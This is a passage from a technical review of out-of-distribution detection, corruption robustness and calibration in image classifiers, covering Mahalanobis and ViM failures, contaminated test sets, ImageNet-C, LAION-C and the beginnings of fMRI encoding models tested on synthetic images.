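| Pretrained ViT, Mahalanobis | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the ConvNeXt trained only on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the ViM and Mahalanobis detectors accepted every black, white and grey picture. The detector based on plain confidence rejected them all but accepted most of the horizontal stripes. With the pretrained vision transformer, the Mahalanobis detector passed all seven tests.

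A rate of 100% on black frames is weaker evidence than it sounds. Standard preprocessing resizes all 400 black pictures to the same dimensions, which makes them practically identical, so the rate can only be 0% or 100%. The grey and single-colour pictures do vary, and the ConvNeXt without pretraining failed on those too. Still, a broken camera sensor may send the same black frame all day, and a detector that accepts it once will accept it every time.

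A detector could do well on photographs and still fail these tests. With the pretrained ConvNeXt, ViM accepted every black, white and grey picture, even though it lowered average FPR95 on the hand-checked photographs to 41.5%, from 47.2% with plain confidence. ViM, Mahalanobis and relative Mahalanobis each failed more than one test on at least 21 of the 26 classifiers. A cosine detector, which compares only the direction of a picture's feature vector with those of the class averages, did so on seven.

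Confidence is safer with some networks but not others, so a user has to test the particular combination of network and detector. With BiT, a large residual network pretrained on ImageNet-21K, confidence failed 11 of the 17 tests and accepted 93.0% of the blurred shuffled photographs, while ViM and Mahalanobis accepted none of the synthetic pictures. With an EfficientNet pretrained on 300 million images, confidence passed every test, while Mahalanobis failed 15 and ViM failed 16.

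One CLIP model was tested without any ImageNet training. A detector that used the model's highest similarity between a picture and a class name failed 15 tests. Applying softmax to the same similarities reduced the failures to one. A likely reason is that synthetic pictures were fairly similar to many class names at once, and softmax cancels the similarity that all the names share. This detector did poorly on the photographs, with an average FPR95 of 79.8%.

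### Short feature vectors

Müller and Hein attribute the Mahalanobis detector's failures to the short feature vectors of blank images. These vectors can lie closer to a class average than the vectors of images that resemble the training data do.

This is possible because familiar pictures are themselves far from their class averages. If the features are rescaled so that each varies independently with a standard deviation of 1 within a class, the squared distance between a training picture and its class average is, on average, equal to the number of features, say 1,000. Samples from a high-dimensional Gaussian are far from its densest point for the same reason. If the features follow bell curves, accepting 95% of familiar pictures requires a squared-distance threshold of about 1,070.

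Suppose every class average has a squared length of 300. A picture whose features are all zero is at a squared distance of 300 from the nearest class, so the detector accepts it easily. An unfamiliar photograph whose features have a squared length of 1,500 and are at right angles to the class averages is at a squared distance of 1,500 + 300 = 1,800, so the detector rejects it. Halving all its features reduces the squared distance to 375 + 300 = 675, which the detector accepts.

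Müller and Hein applied this rescaling to SwinV2-B, using hand-checked photographs from Bitterwolf and colleagues as the unfamiliar pictures. The Mahalanobis detector rejected every photograph when they doubled the features, and accepted every one when they halved the features or shrank them further, all the way to zero.

The same short feature vector can explain why confidence-based detectors often reject blank pictures. When the features are near zero, the logits depend mostly on the last layer's offsets, which usually give no class a large lead. ViM can also miss such a picture. If the residual and all 1,000 logits are near zero, the extra "none of these" class gets a probability of only about 1/1,001, so ViM scores the picture as very familiar.

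Mahalanobis++, which gives every feature vector the same length, reduced the number of failed tests to 0, from 5 on a ConvNeXtV2, 10 on a SwinV2 and 14 on a transformer pretrained with CLIP. It also helped with photographs, lowering average FPR95 over 44 networks and five test sets from 42.5% to 34.9%, though FPR95 rose from 49.5% to 52.0% on one ResNet-50.

The vision transformer that did well with ordinary Mahalanobis did so because of its training recipe, a tuned mixture of image alterations and regularisation called augreg. Its feature vectors vary little in length, and their length does not correlate with the Mahalanobis score. A second version started from the same pretrained weights but was fine-tuned with a different learning rate and different image alterations. It was slightly more accurate, at 85.1% against 84.5%, but its FPR95 with ordinary Mahalanobis on the hand-checked photographs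 was 69.8% instead of 31.3%, a difference that could not be predicted from accuracy. Müller and Hein do not know why the original recipe produces such regular features.

Feature length convincingly explains many of the failures, but it cannot be the only cause. Dividing features by their length helps, but it also makes the classes more alike in spread, which improves the fit of the shared covariance matrix, so the improvement does not show which change mattered. Some detectors that ignore length also still accept blank images. On DeiT3-B, a transformer trained only on ImageNet, the nearest-neighbour detector failed 15 of Bitterwolf and colleagues' tests and the cosine detector failed seven. Both accepted the black image, so in that network the features of a black image must point in a similar direction to those of familiar images.

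### Known classes in the test sets

Bitterwolf and colleagues found contamination in popular OOD test sets, and the amount varies widely between sets. The shares below leave out unclear pictures.

| Test set | Pictures showing an ImageNet class |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, easy | 53.4% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, hard (SSB-hard) | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
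| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some categories overlap with ImageNet by definition. For example, Places has a "hayfield" category, and ImageNet has a class for hay. Other overlaps are accidental, such as a zebra among the "striped" textures or a plate beside a table knife.

Such errors penalise a detector for recognising what is in the picture. If a share c of the test set shows known classes, and the detector accepts a share a of those pictures and a share f of the truly unfamiliar ones, its measured FPR95 is

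ca + (1 − c)f

On Places, where c is 0.595, a detector that accepts 95% of the known pictures and rejects every unfamiliar one scores 56.5%. A worse detector that accepts only 50% of the known pictures and 20% of the unfamiliar ones scores 37.9%, which looks much better because lower scores count as better.

Real networks show the same effect. One test picture shows a flying fox with oranges in the background. A vision transformer identified the oranges, an ImageNet class, with high confidence, which the benchmark counted as a mistake. A ResNet-50 predicted "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, which the benchmark counted as a successful rejection.

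Removing the known classes lowered a vision transformer's FPR95 on Places by 19.6 percentage points with plain confidence and by 26.3 with Mahalanobis. On Species, the reductions were 25.6 and 33.2 points. The contamination had therefore made both detectors look worse and reduced Mahalanobis's measured advantage. More than 85% of the Species images that one strong detector appeared to get wrong contained a known class.

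SSB-hard is still in use, which makes some recent scores hard to interpret. If 41.6% of its pictures show known classes, a detector that accepts 95% of those cannot have an FPR95 below about 39.5%. Yet the best score with EVA02-L is 33.1%. That detector must be rejecting many pictures that do contain a known class, perhaps because the object is small or in the background, and these rejections improve its score.

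Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects), the hand-checked set used above, to replace the contaminated sets. It has 5,879 pictures in 64 classes. They inspected each picture themselves, using a classifier's five best guesses as a reminder of what to look for, and removed any that were doubtful. They also excluded anything that fitted even one of the names ImageNet gives a class. For example, they left out the Sumatran orangutan because one name for the relevant class is "orangutan", although another refers only to the Bornean species.

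Results on NINCO vary widely by class. The best detector, Mahalanobis on a pretrained vision transformer, accepted 91% of cat-faced spiders, which the network often took for barn spiders, and 84% of doughnuts, which it took for bagels. It accepted no gramophones. With the pretrained ConvNeXt, Mahalanobis accepted 87.5% of the gramophones, while a detector using only the same network's confidence rejected them all. So Mahalanobis can also miss distinctive objects that another detector catches.

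### Unfamiliar pictures inside ImageNet

The familiar pictures in the comparison have errors too. For the hard test by Rozumnyi and colleagues, two trained annotators independently judged each of the 2,597 candidate pictures, and a third joined them to settle disagreements. They found 655 unfamiliar pictures, which make up the test, and 962 that showed an ImageNet class. They could not decide on the remaining 980.

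Even explicit human judgements that an image showed no ImageNet class were unreliable. The relabelling project that supplied the candidates had marked 474 of them this way, but the new annotators confirmed only 205 and found an ImageNet class in 197.

These errors also affect the threshold. A detector that accepts 95% of the 50,000 validation pictures rejects 2,500, and standard practice counts all of them as false alarms. The best classifier and detector in the study rejected about 36% of the 655 unfamiliar pictures, or roughly 230, so around 9% of the supposed false alarms would be correct rejections. This probably affects published rankings only modestly, since all detectors are tested on the same labels, but the better a detector gets, the more these labels will lower its score.

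### Learning the dataset instead of the difference

Benchmarks also supply OOD pictures for choosing a detector's settings, and researchers often check the fitted detector on other pictures from the same OOD dataset. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, point out that a detector can pass this check by learning to recognise that dataset. For instance, if all the OOD pictures are close-ups of fabric, it may learn to detect fabric.

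Each detector was fitted twice, once using half of the pictures from the OOD test dataset and once using only other OOD datasets. Both versions were then tested on the same remaining pictures, so the difference in AUROC measures how much the detector gained from having seen the test dataset. The table gives averages over 11 ImageNet networks and six CIFAR-100 architectures.

| What the fit could use | ImageNet, dataset seen | ImageNet, dataset new | CIFAR-100, dataset seen | CIFAR-100, dataset new |
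|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a fixed formula) | 89.13% | 89.13% | 80.84% | 80.84% |
| 13 summary scores | 92.09% | 90.15% | 85.23% | 80.42% |
| All the features | 98.91% | 91.65% | 94.51% | 74.70% |

The fixed formula uses d_c, the squared Mahalanobis distance from a picture's length-normalised features to the average of class c:

S(x) = log min_c d_c(x) − log Var_c d_c(x)

Here a high score marks a picture as unfamiliar. The score is low when a picture is close to one class and its distances to the classes differ widely.

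With all the features available, the fitted detector beats this formula on ImageNet by 9.78 points in the usual check, but by only 2.52 points on a new dataset. On CIFAR-100, it does worse on a new dataset than the formula that needed no fitting.

The number of fitted weights does not explain the loss. When Lee and Kang replaced the 13 summary scores with 13 random directions in the feature space, which need the same number of weights, the gap became several times larger. The summary scores describe a picture's distances to the classes without identifying the nearest class, whereas the random directions give some information about which class that is. A fit on the random directions can therefore learn, for example, that the pictures in one OOD dataset tend to lie near "doormat".

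Choosing one constant on the test dataset inflated AUROC by 0.52 points on ImageNet and 1.53 on CIFAR-100. OpenOOD's standard practice of choosing it on a separate validation dataset caused no inflation. ODIN's original results relied on tuning two settings on test data.

### Red ink and black ink

In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) found that, contrary to what one would expect, detectors can notice an unfamiliar object more easily when it resembles the training data. They trained networks to classify skin lesions as malignant or benign using only pictures without ink marks, then tested detectors on pictures with ink. The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink, which is similar in colour to the lesions, than for black ink.

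The name comes from a psychology experiment in which people counting passes between basketball players in white often failed to see someone in a black gorilla suit. The comparison with detectors is loose. Anthony and colleagues propose that a change of colour can move the features mainly along directions in which they normally vary a lot, so that even a large change adds little to the Mahalanobis distance. Removing such directions reduced the effect for several feature-based detectors.

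The study tested 40 detectors on seven benchmarks made from skin pictures, chest X-rays and photographs of industrial parts. Most detectors did worse when the unfamiliar mark differed in colour from the region the classifier needs, and performance fell more on average for feature-based detectors than for those based on a network's outputs. The team also recoloured the calibration charts visible in some skin pictures to check that colour itself was responsible.

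None of these tests used ImageNet, and two of the industrial test sets had only 16 and 18 unfamiliar pictures. The effect also concerns small marks in otherwise ordinary pictures. Colour charts covering more of the frame were easy to detect in every colour, so the result does not explain why detectors accept a completely black frame.

### Can a detector learn to recognise everything else?

A better benchmark can reveal more failures, but it cannot include every possible unfamiliar picture. Lee and Kang note that theory gives no general guarantee that a detector fitted to one OOD source will work on another. They cite Fang and colleagues, who examined the question in the 2022 paper *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*

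In that paper, detection is learnable if some training method, given enough familiar examples, gets arbitrarily close to the best possible performance whatever the OOD source. Fang and colleagues prove that this requires a single rule that is the best possible for both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Such a rule may not exist when the two sources overlap. Suppose "fog" is a known class, some photographs of fog are uniformly grey, and a broken camera also produces uniformly grey frames. A detector that correctly accepts the grey photographs of fog will also wrongly accept the camera's frames, however many photographs of fog it is trained on.

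NINCO's strict definition avoids this example because it does not count a picture showing a known class as OOD. Fang and colleagues also prove impossibility results for non-overlapping sources, under certain conditions on the set of rules the method can choose from. Familiar examples alone do not show the method where the familiar region ends.

These theorems leave room for detection in practice. Fang and colleagues stress that some of their conditions may fail in real applications, and they identify situations in which detection is learnable. The theorems rule out a general guarantee against every source in a broad family, which would have to cover failures that nobody has anticipated. An engineer who knows that cameras sometimes return black frames can still reject any picture whose pixels all have the same value, without any learning.

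### Do detectors measure the right thing?

Li and colleagues raise a different objection in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, the 2025 paper that also tested flows of several sizes. They argue that scores taken from a classifier do not measure whether a picture came from a different source. Confidence measures how clearly the classifier prefers one known label to the others. A feature distance measures how unusual the picture is, judged by the features learned to tell those labels apart.

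Detectors that use a classifier's confidence or its features can reject familiar pictures and accept unfamiliar ones. A familiar picture can produce low confidence if it is ambiguous, or unusual features if it shows an unusual pose. A classifier for cats and dogs may be certain about an aeroplane if the picture happens to contain a feature that separates cats from dogs. If a familiar and an unfamiliar picture have identical features, no detector that uses only those features can distinguish them. Li and colleagues argue that larger networks, more data, outlier exposure and combining features with logits do not remove the mismatch between what these detectors measure and whether a picture is familiar.

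The argument is right about what training guarantees, but the features of large ImageNet networks contain more information than it might suggest. Detectors usually lack information about which differences between familiar and unfamiliar images to look for. Lee and Kang's detector separated the two almost perfectly once it was given part of the OOD dataset, and image-text models likewise did far better when given the true names of the unfamiliar objects.

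Many users care more about whether the answer is likely to be right than about where a picture came from. For that purpose, low confidence is a sensible reason to reject even a familiar picture if it is too blurred to classify. But confidence must then be low whenever the answer is unreliable, and the ConvNeXt without pretraining was confident enough to pass the threshold on 60.5% of the horizontal stripe images, none of which had a correct class.

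## Measuring how accuracy and calibration fall as images degrade

A blurred photograph of a dog still shows a dog, so researchers can measure how a classifier's accuracy changes as the blur gets stronger. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the standard test of this kind. It contains 75 corrupted versions of each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, covering 15 kinds of corruption at five severities each.

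| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise; shot noise (from the graininess of light itself); impulse noise |
| Blur | Out of focus; frosted glass; moving camera; zooming camera |
| Weather | Snow; frost; fog; brightness |
| Digital | Contrast; elastic stretching; pixelation; JPEG compression |

The rules discourage training on these corruptions because the test is meant to measure how well a network performs on types of damage absent from its training data. Hendrycks and Dietterich supply four extra corruptions for tuning, but many later studies test on all 19.

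### Corruption error

Some corruptions hide more than others, so a plain average of error rates would mostly reflect the hardest ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide by the errors of AlexNet, the 2012 network. If E_s is a network's error rate at severity s of one corruption, and A_s is AlexNet's, the corruption error is

CE = (E_1 + … + E_5) / (A_1 + … + A_5)

The average over the 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error, or mCE. A second measure counts only the errors that the corruption adds to those on clean pictures:

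Relative CE = ((E_1 − E_clean) + … + (E_5 − E_clean)) / ((A_1 − A_clean) + … + (A_5 − A_clean))

Here are made-up error rates for fog.

| Network | Clean | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| Newer network | 20% | 30% | 45% | 60% | 75% | 90% |

The newer network's errors in fog add up to 300 and AlexNet's to 350, so the newer network's CE is 86%. But fog adds 200 points of error to the newer network and only 150 to AlexNet, so the newer network's relative CE is 133%.

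Real networks showed much the same pattern.

| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7% | 105.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4% | 92.8% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2% | 88.6% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2% | 80.1% |

An mCE of 76.7% means that ResNet-50's errors were about three quarters as frequent as AlexNet's, not that it got 76.7% of the pictures wrong. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded from the relative figures that robustness in itself had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet. That is a little harsh, because the relative measure penalizes a network for making fewer errors on clean pictures. In the fog example, both networks end at 90%, but the better one gets a worse relative score because it started with fewer errors. The larger and more densely connected networks in the lower rows improved on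 both measures. DenseNet-121 beat ResNet-50 on corrupted pictures while doing worse on clean ones.

### Does confidence fall as fast as accuracy?

A user can live with a drop in accuracy if the classifier's confidence drops with it. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers given with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the pictures:

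ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Suppose a classifier labels 100 sharp pictures and then blurred copies of them, always with a confidence of either 90% or 60%.

| Pictures | At 90% confidence | At 60% confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 60, of which 54 right | 40, of which 24 right | 0 |
| Blurred | 40, of which 28 right | 60, of which 30 right | 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.14 |

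Blur lowers the classifier's average confidence from 78% to 72%, but its accuracy falls from 78% to 58%, leaving it overconfident by 14 percentage points.

A classifier can have a low ECE and still be useless. With ten equally common classes, a network that assigned 10% to every class for every image would be right a tenth of the time and have an ECE of zero. A network that drifts to the optimal constant solution can therefore look perfectly calibrated while ignoring its input. ECE also depends on the choice of bins, so most studies report other scores with it.

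### Deep ensembles under increasing damage

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, compared popular methods for improving confidence values, using 16 corruptions at five severities. The methods included temperature scaling, with the temperature chosen on undistorted held-out images, and deep ensembles, which train several networks from different random starting weights and average their probabilities. If three networks each give "cat" 90%, the average is 90%. If one of them instead gives "dog" 90% and "cat" 10%, the average for "cat" drops to 63%. An ensemble is therefore less confident when its networks' answers vary with their starting weights.

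The table gives the median ECE over the 80 corrupted test sets and the upper quartile, which a quarter of the sets exceed.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
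| Uncertain last layer (variational) | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.106 | 0.148 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

All the methods were well calibrated on lightly damaged pictures, and all got worse as the damage increased. Temperature scaling failed early, because a temperature that is right for clean pictures is too low for badly damaged ones. The ensemble degraded least, and five networks gave most of the benefit of ten. Modelling uncertainty only in the last layer helped little. Kristiadi and colleagues proved that doing so limits confidence far from the training data, but they estimated the uncertainty differently, and a blurred photograph is not far from the training data in their sense.

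It is less clear whether ensembling itself produces the benefit. Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in a single network and saw no improvement under medium or heavy damage, but *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022) found that larger single networks can match an ensemble's benefits. In *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (2023), ensembles of fine-tuned transformers were mostly calibrated about as well as single ones.

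Evidence from more natural changes favours ensembles. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 networks on eight tasks and tested them on pictures from sources such as new hospitals, scanners and wildlife cameras. Ensembles of three networks were better calibrated than their members, and ensembles of networks fine-tuned from large pretrained models were the best calibrated. Single networks were better calibrated when the set of pictures used to choose the temperature also included some unrelated photographs of textures, about a tenth as many as the ordinary pictures. Adding these photographs often made the calibration of ensembles worse.

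*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that the ECE of ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, three recent designs with extensive pretraining, fell as the severity on ImageNet-C rose. These networks are underconfident on ordinary ImageNet pictures. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time on those pictures with an ECE of 0.094, while an older, less accurate vision transformer had an ECE of 0.038.

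Calibration can improve on damaged pictures even when confidence falls more slowly than accuracy. A network that is 77% confident and 86% accurate on clean pictures has a gap of nine points. If damage cuts accuracy to 70% and confidence only to 69%, the gap shrinks to one point because the initial underconfidence offsets the slower fall in confidence. Correcting the underconfidence on clean pictures removes this offset, and for EVA at severity 5, temperature scaling made the ECE 0.034 higher than leaving the network alone. When Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned networks on skin images and corrupted those, calibration error again rose alongside classification error. The initial underconfidence seems to come from the training recipe and from pretraining on similar pictures, so a user with a specialised task can't count on it.

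### Accuracy on the line

Testing a new network on every kind of damage takes a lot of work, and often there are no labels to test it with. Its accuracy on ordinary pictures is a surprisingly good guide to its accuracy on damaged ones. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) plotted the accuracy of more than 3,000 models on shifted pictures against their accuracy on ordinary ones. In many cases the points fell almost exactly on a straight line. The line held for convolutional networks, transformers and older methods such as nearest neighbours. Training for longer or on more of the same data moved a model along the line but not off it.

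The line is straightest on a probit scale, which replaces an accuracy p with Φ⁻¹(p), the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the area below it. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0 and one of 84% becomes about 1. The relationship is then

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy) + b

With a = 0.8 and b = −0.5, for instance, models with ordinary accuracies of 80%, 90% and 95% would have shifted accuracies of 57%, 70% and 79%. These drops are large but can be predicted from ordinary accuracy.

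| Ordinary pictures | Shifted pictures | R² of the line |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a re-collected test set | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite images | Later years, worst region | 0.984 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 0.44 |

A simple model shows where such a line can come from. Let two classes be round, bell-shaped clouds with centres μ and −μ and standard deviation σ. A linear classifier with weights θ is then right with probability Φ(θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖)), so its accuracy on the probit scale is just θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖). Now let the shift multiply the centre by α, multiply the spread by γ, and move the centre by β in a random direction Δ. The new accuracy on the probit scale is

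(α/γ) × (old value) + (β/(γσ)) × (θ·Δ/‖θ‖)

The last term depends on the classifier, but in d dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given θ, so the term is only about 1/√d in size. With thousands of dimensions, the term is nearly zero, and all the classifiers lie on one line with slope α/γ.

The same model also explains the failure on Gaussian noise. Photographs vary a lot in overall brightness but little in the differences between neighbouring pixels, and noise that is independent at each pixel adds the same amount of variation to both. So if two classifiers have the same ordinary accuracy, the one that relies more on fine differences will lose more accuracy. Miller and colleagues tested this by adding noise with the same pattern of variation as CIFAR-10 images, and R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

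Their clearest exception is a set of networks that detect tumours in tissue slides. All had about 95% accuracy on slides from familiar hospitals, but on slides from a new hospital their accuracy ranged from roughly 50% (guessing) to 95%. This is a severe case of underspecification, whereas the straight lines elsewhere show that it can also be slight. Pretraining on other data can also lift a model off the line, as it did for wildlife cameras but not for satellite images. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy training data combined with irrelevant features can even reverse the slope, so that models with better ordinary accuracy do worse on shifted data.

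Using the line requires a and b, and finding those normally takes labelled shifted pictures for at least a few models. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) offers a way to estimate them from how often pairs of networks agree, which can be measured without labels. When accuracies follow a line, agreement rates tend to follow nearly the same line. Suppose one pair agrees on 90% of ordinary pictures and 70% of shifted ones, and another pair on 80% and 57%. These two points give a = 0.8 and b = −0.5, which predict 79% accuracy on the shifted pictures for a network with 95% ordinary accuracy. The method still assumes that the accuracies follow a line, and they may not if the agreement rates scatter widely.

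Claims of robustness should be read alongside a model's accuracy on ordinary images. *CNS-Bench* (2025), which tests classifiers on gradually changing images, found that larger networks lose less accuracy because they are more accurate on ordinary images, not because they have more parameters.

### When blur is no longer unfamiliar

All these curves show how a network handles unfamiliar images only if damaged pictures are new to it. They were new to networks trained only on ImageNet, but many recent models have trained on hundreds of millions of images from the web, where blurred, noisy, foggy and heavily compressed pictures are common. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched LAION-400M, a widely used collection of web images, and easily found pictures resembling the ImageNet-C corruptions. A high score on ImageNet-C may therefore mean that a model handles unfamiliar images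 well, or only that it was trained on similar ones.

Their replacement, LAION-C, uses six distortions that hardly ever occur on the web, again at five severities:

- Mosaic replaces each tile of the picture with another photograph of similar colour.
- Vertical lines redraws the picture in short, bent strokes.
- Glitch displaces blocks of the picture and shifts its colour channels.
- Checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares.
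- Shapes covers the picture with circles, squares and stars.
- Stickers covers it with small patches cut from other photographs.

The task has only 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair, so that people can do it too. Nineteen students each saw a picture for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to click on a class. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five severities. Random guessing would be right about 6% of the time.

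| Distortion | EVA-G (best network) | ViT-H, pretrained on LAION | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | ResNet-50 | Best human | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 67.5% | 57.3% | 54.1% | 50.2% | 19.9% | 55.2% | 47.0% |
| Mosaic | 48.8% | 45.2% | 42.8% | 34.9% | 28.0% | 58.0% | 50.8% |
| Lines | 53.6% | 51.2% | 45.4% | 37.0% | 18.8% | 55.3% | 43.6% |
| Glitch | 70.8% | 69.8% | 65.1% | 46.2% | 20.8% | 78.7% | 71.0% |
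| Checkerboard | 97.2% | 88.2% | 80.1% | 84.4% | 23.4% | 63.4% | 53.1% |
| Shapes | 81.0% | 64.4% | 54.2% | 60.9% | 21.2% | 40.4% | 34.3% |
| Stickers | 53.4% | 24.6% | 36.5% | 38.1% | 7.0% | 35.7% | 29.1% |

Hendrycks and Dietterich called the classifiers of 2019 "decidedly subhuman" on corrupted pictures. On LAION-C, the best network beats the best human score overall, though its lead comes entirely from the last three distortions. Each student saw only two of the six distortions, so the "best human" column combines different people. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of how the vision-language models of 2026 perform.

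The networks seem to succeed differently from people. At the highest severity, shapes and stickers hide more than 90% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that some networks identify the class from small patches of background. They also measured error consistency, the degree to which two observers fail on the same pictures beyond what chance would produce. If each observer is right half the time, by chance they will both be right or both be wrong on half the pictures. If they actually match on 70%, the consistency is (0.7 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.4. Consistency between networks and people reached only about 0.4. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026), a later comparison over a range of distortions, likewise found that one person's mistakes predict another person's better than they predict any model's. Human accuracy also varied less across distortions than the models' did.

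Models could score low on LAION-C because the distortions are unfamiliar or because they destroy the information needed to recognize the picture. To help separate these explanations, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the ViT-H on pictures with the same six distortions. Its accuracy on the most severe vertical lines rose from 19.4% to 90.0%, so those pictures still contained the information, and the network had failed to use it before fine-tuning. Stickers remained the hardest distortion, with average accuracy rising from 24.6% to 67.4%. The experiment also shows that the benchmark would quickly lose its value if developers trained on it.

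ImageNet-C scores are still informative about how networks rank. Across 40 networks, the rank correlation between ImageNet-C and LAION-C was 0.66, so the two tests order about five in six pairs of networks the same way. ImageNet-C is still widely used, and *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), a survey of methods that adjust a network while it is running, lists it among the field's standard tests. Tests of vision-language models have also adopted its format. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies 19 corruptions at five severities to pictures paired with multiple-choice questions, and *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) reports that larger vision-language models are not necessarily more robust.

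Blur still lowers these models' accuracy, even though it is familiar to them. In *The Illusion of Grounding* (2026), four open vision-language models answered 92.5% to 94.2% of questions correctly under clean conditions. With blurred pictures and misleading documents, their accuracy fell to between 41.3% and 59.9%, with an ECE of 0.156 to 0.303. The documents caused part of that drop, but accuracy also broke down under heavy blur alone.

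### Where the curves end

Severe corruption can hide the object in an image. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out severity 5 of ImageNet-C because this happens often at that level. If noise replaces the whole picture, a program can still compute an error rate from the original label, such as "dog", but the errors are no longer mistakes about anything in the picture. Static that was never a photograph has no label, so accuracy is undefined, as are corruption error and ECE, which are calculated from accuracy. The agreement method would still produce a number for static, but it would be meaningless.

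When an image belongs to none of the classes a network was trained on, accuracy can't be measured, but confidence can still be scored because it should be low. In a separate test, Ovadia and colleagues showed pictures of house numbers to networks trained on CIFAR-10. Temperature scaling spread the probabilities most evenly on these pictures, although ensembles had been clearly better on degraded photographs, so a method's rank on one kind of input may not hold for the other.

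Consistency can also be measured without labels. Alongside ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich published sequences in which a picture changes slightly from frame to frame, and counted how often a model's top answer changed. When the picture gradually changed size, a ResNet-18 changed its answer between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time. But consistent answers can still be meaningless. A network that labels 99.3% of random static "chain mail" gives two random samples of static the same label almost 99% of the time.

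Computing a detector's FPR95 and AUROC requires only labels for which images are familiar and which are not, so both metrics apply to static as well as to photographs of unknown animals. It is less clear when a model should abstain on a damaged photograph, because rejecting a lightly blurred dog discards a correct answer, while accepting one blurred beyond recognition means accepting a guess.

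## Brain-response models trained on photographs and tested on synthetic images

A scanner can record a person's brain response to white noise, gratings or any other pattern. Researchers can therefore measure how far off a model's predicted responses are, even for an image such as white noise that has no correct class.

A model that predicts brain responses to images is called an encoding model. Many researchers train encoding models on the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD), which contains eight people's responses to more than 70,000 photographs of everyday scenes. The responses come from functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen that accompany neural activity. *A 7T fMRI dataset of synthetic images for out-of-distribution modeling of vision* (Gifford, Cichy and colleagues, 2026) describes NSD-synthetic, which contains the same eight people's fMRI responses to 284 synthetic images.

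| Class | Images | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Spiral gratings | 112 | Pinwheels, rings and spirals, from coarse to fine |
| Chromatic noise | 64 | Soft noise in 16 hues |
| Single words | 40 | Short words at five positions |
| Noise | 16 | White, blocky and soft grey noise |
| Contrast modulation | 16 | Scenes faded towards grey |
| Phase-coherence modulation | 16 | Scenes partly or wholly scrambled |
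| Manipulated scenes | 12 | Scenes turned upside down, reduced to black and white, or drawn in lines |
| Natural scenes | 8 | Ordinary scenes in greyscale |

### From a picture to a predicted response

Gifford and colleagues' main encoding model has two parts. The first is AlexNet, already trained on ImageNet, whose activations in all eight layers describe the picture. A standard compression method, principal component analysis, reduces these activations to 250 numbers, g₁ to g₂₅₀. The second part is a linear regression for each point v on the surface of the cortex:

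predicted response at v = w_v1 g₁ + … + w_v250 g₂₅₀ + b_v

AlexNet's weights stay fixed. The regression learns only the 250 weights and the offset for each point, using 9,000 photographs that no other participant saw. Predictions for a grating could therefore be wrong because AlexNet's features lack the relevant information, or because the regression combines those features in a way that works only for photographs.

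The team tested the model on 284 other photographs and on the 284 synthetic images. At each point, they correlated the predicted and measured responses across the images, then squared the correlation to get the share of variance the model explains.

### Why the score needs a ceiling

The same picture produces a somewhat different measurement each time, so even a perfect model could not explain all the variance. The noise ceiling is the most that any model could explain. Let s be the standard deviation of the part of the response that depends on the picture, divided by the standard deviation of the noise. Averaging n showings of each picture divides the noise variance by n, so

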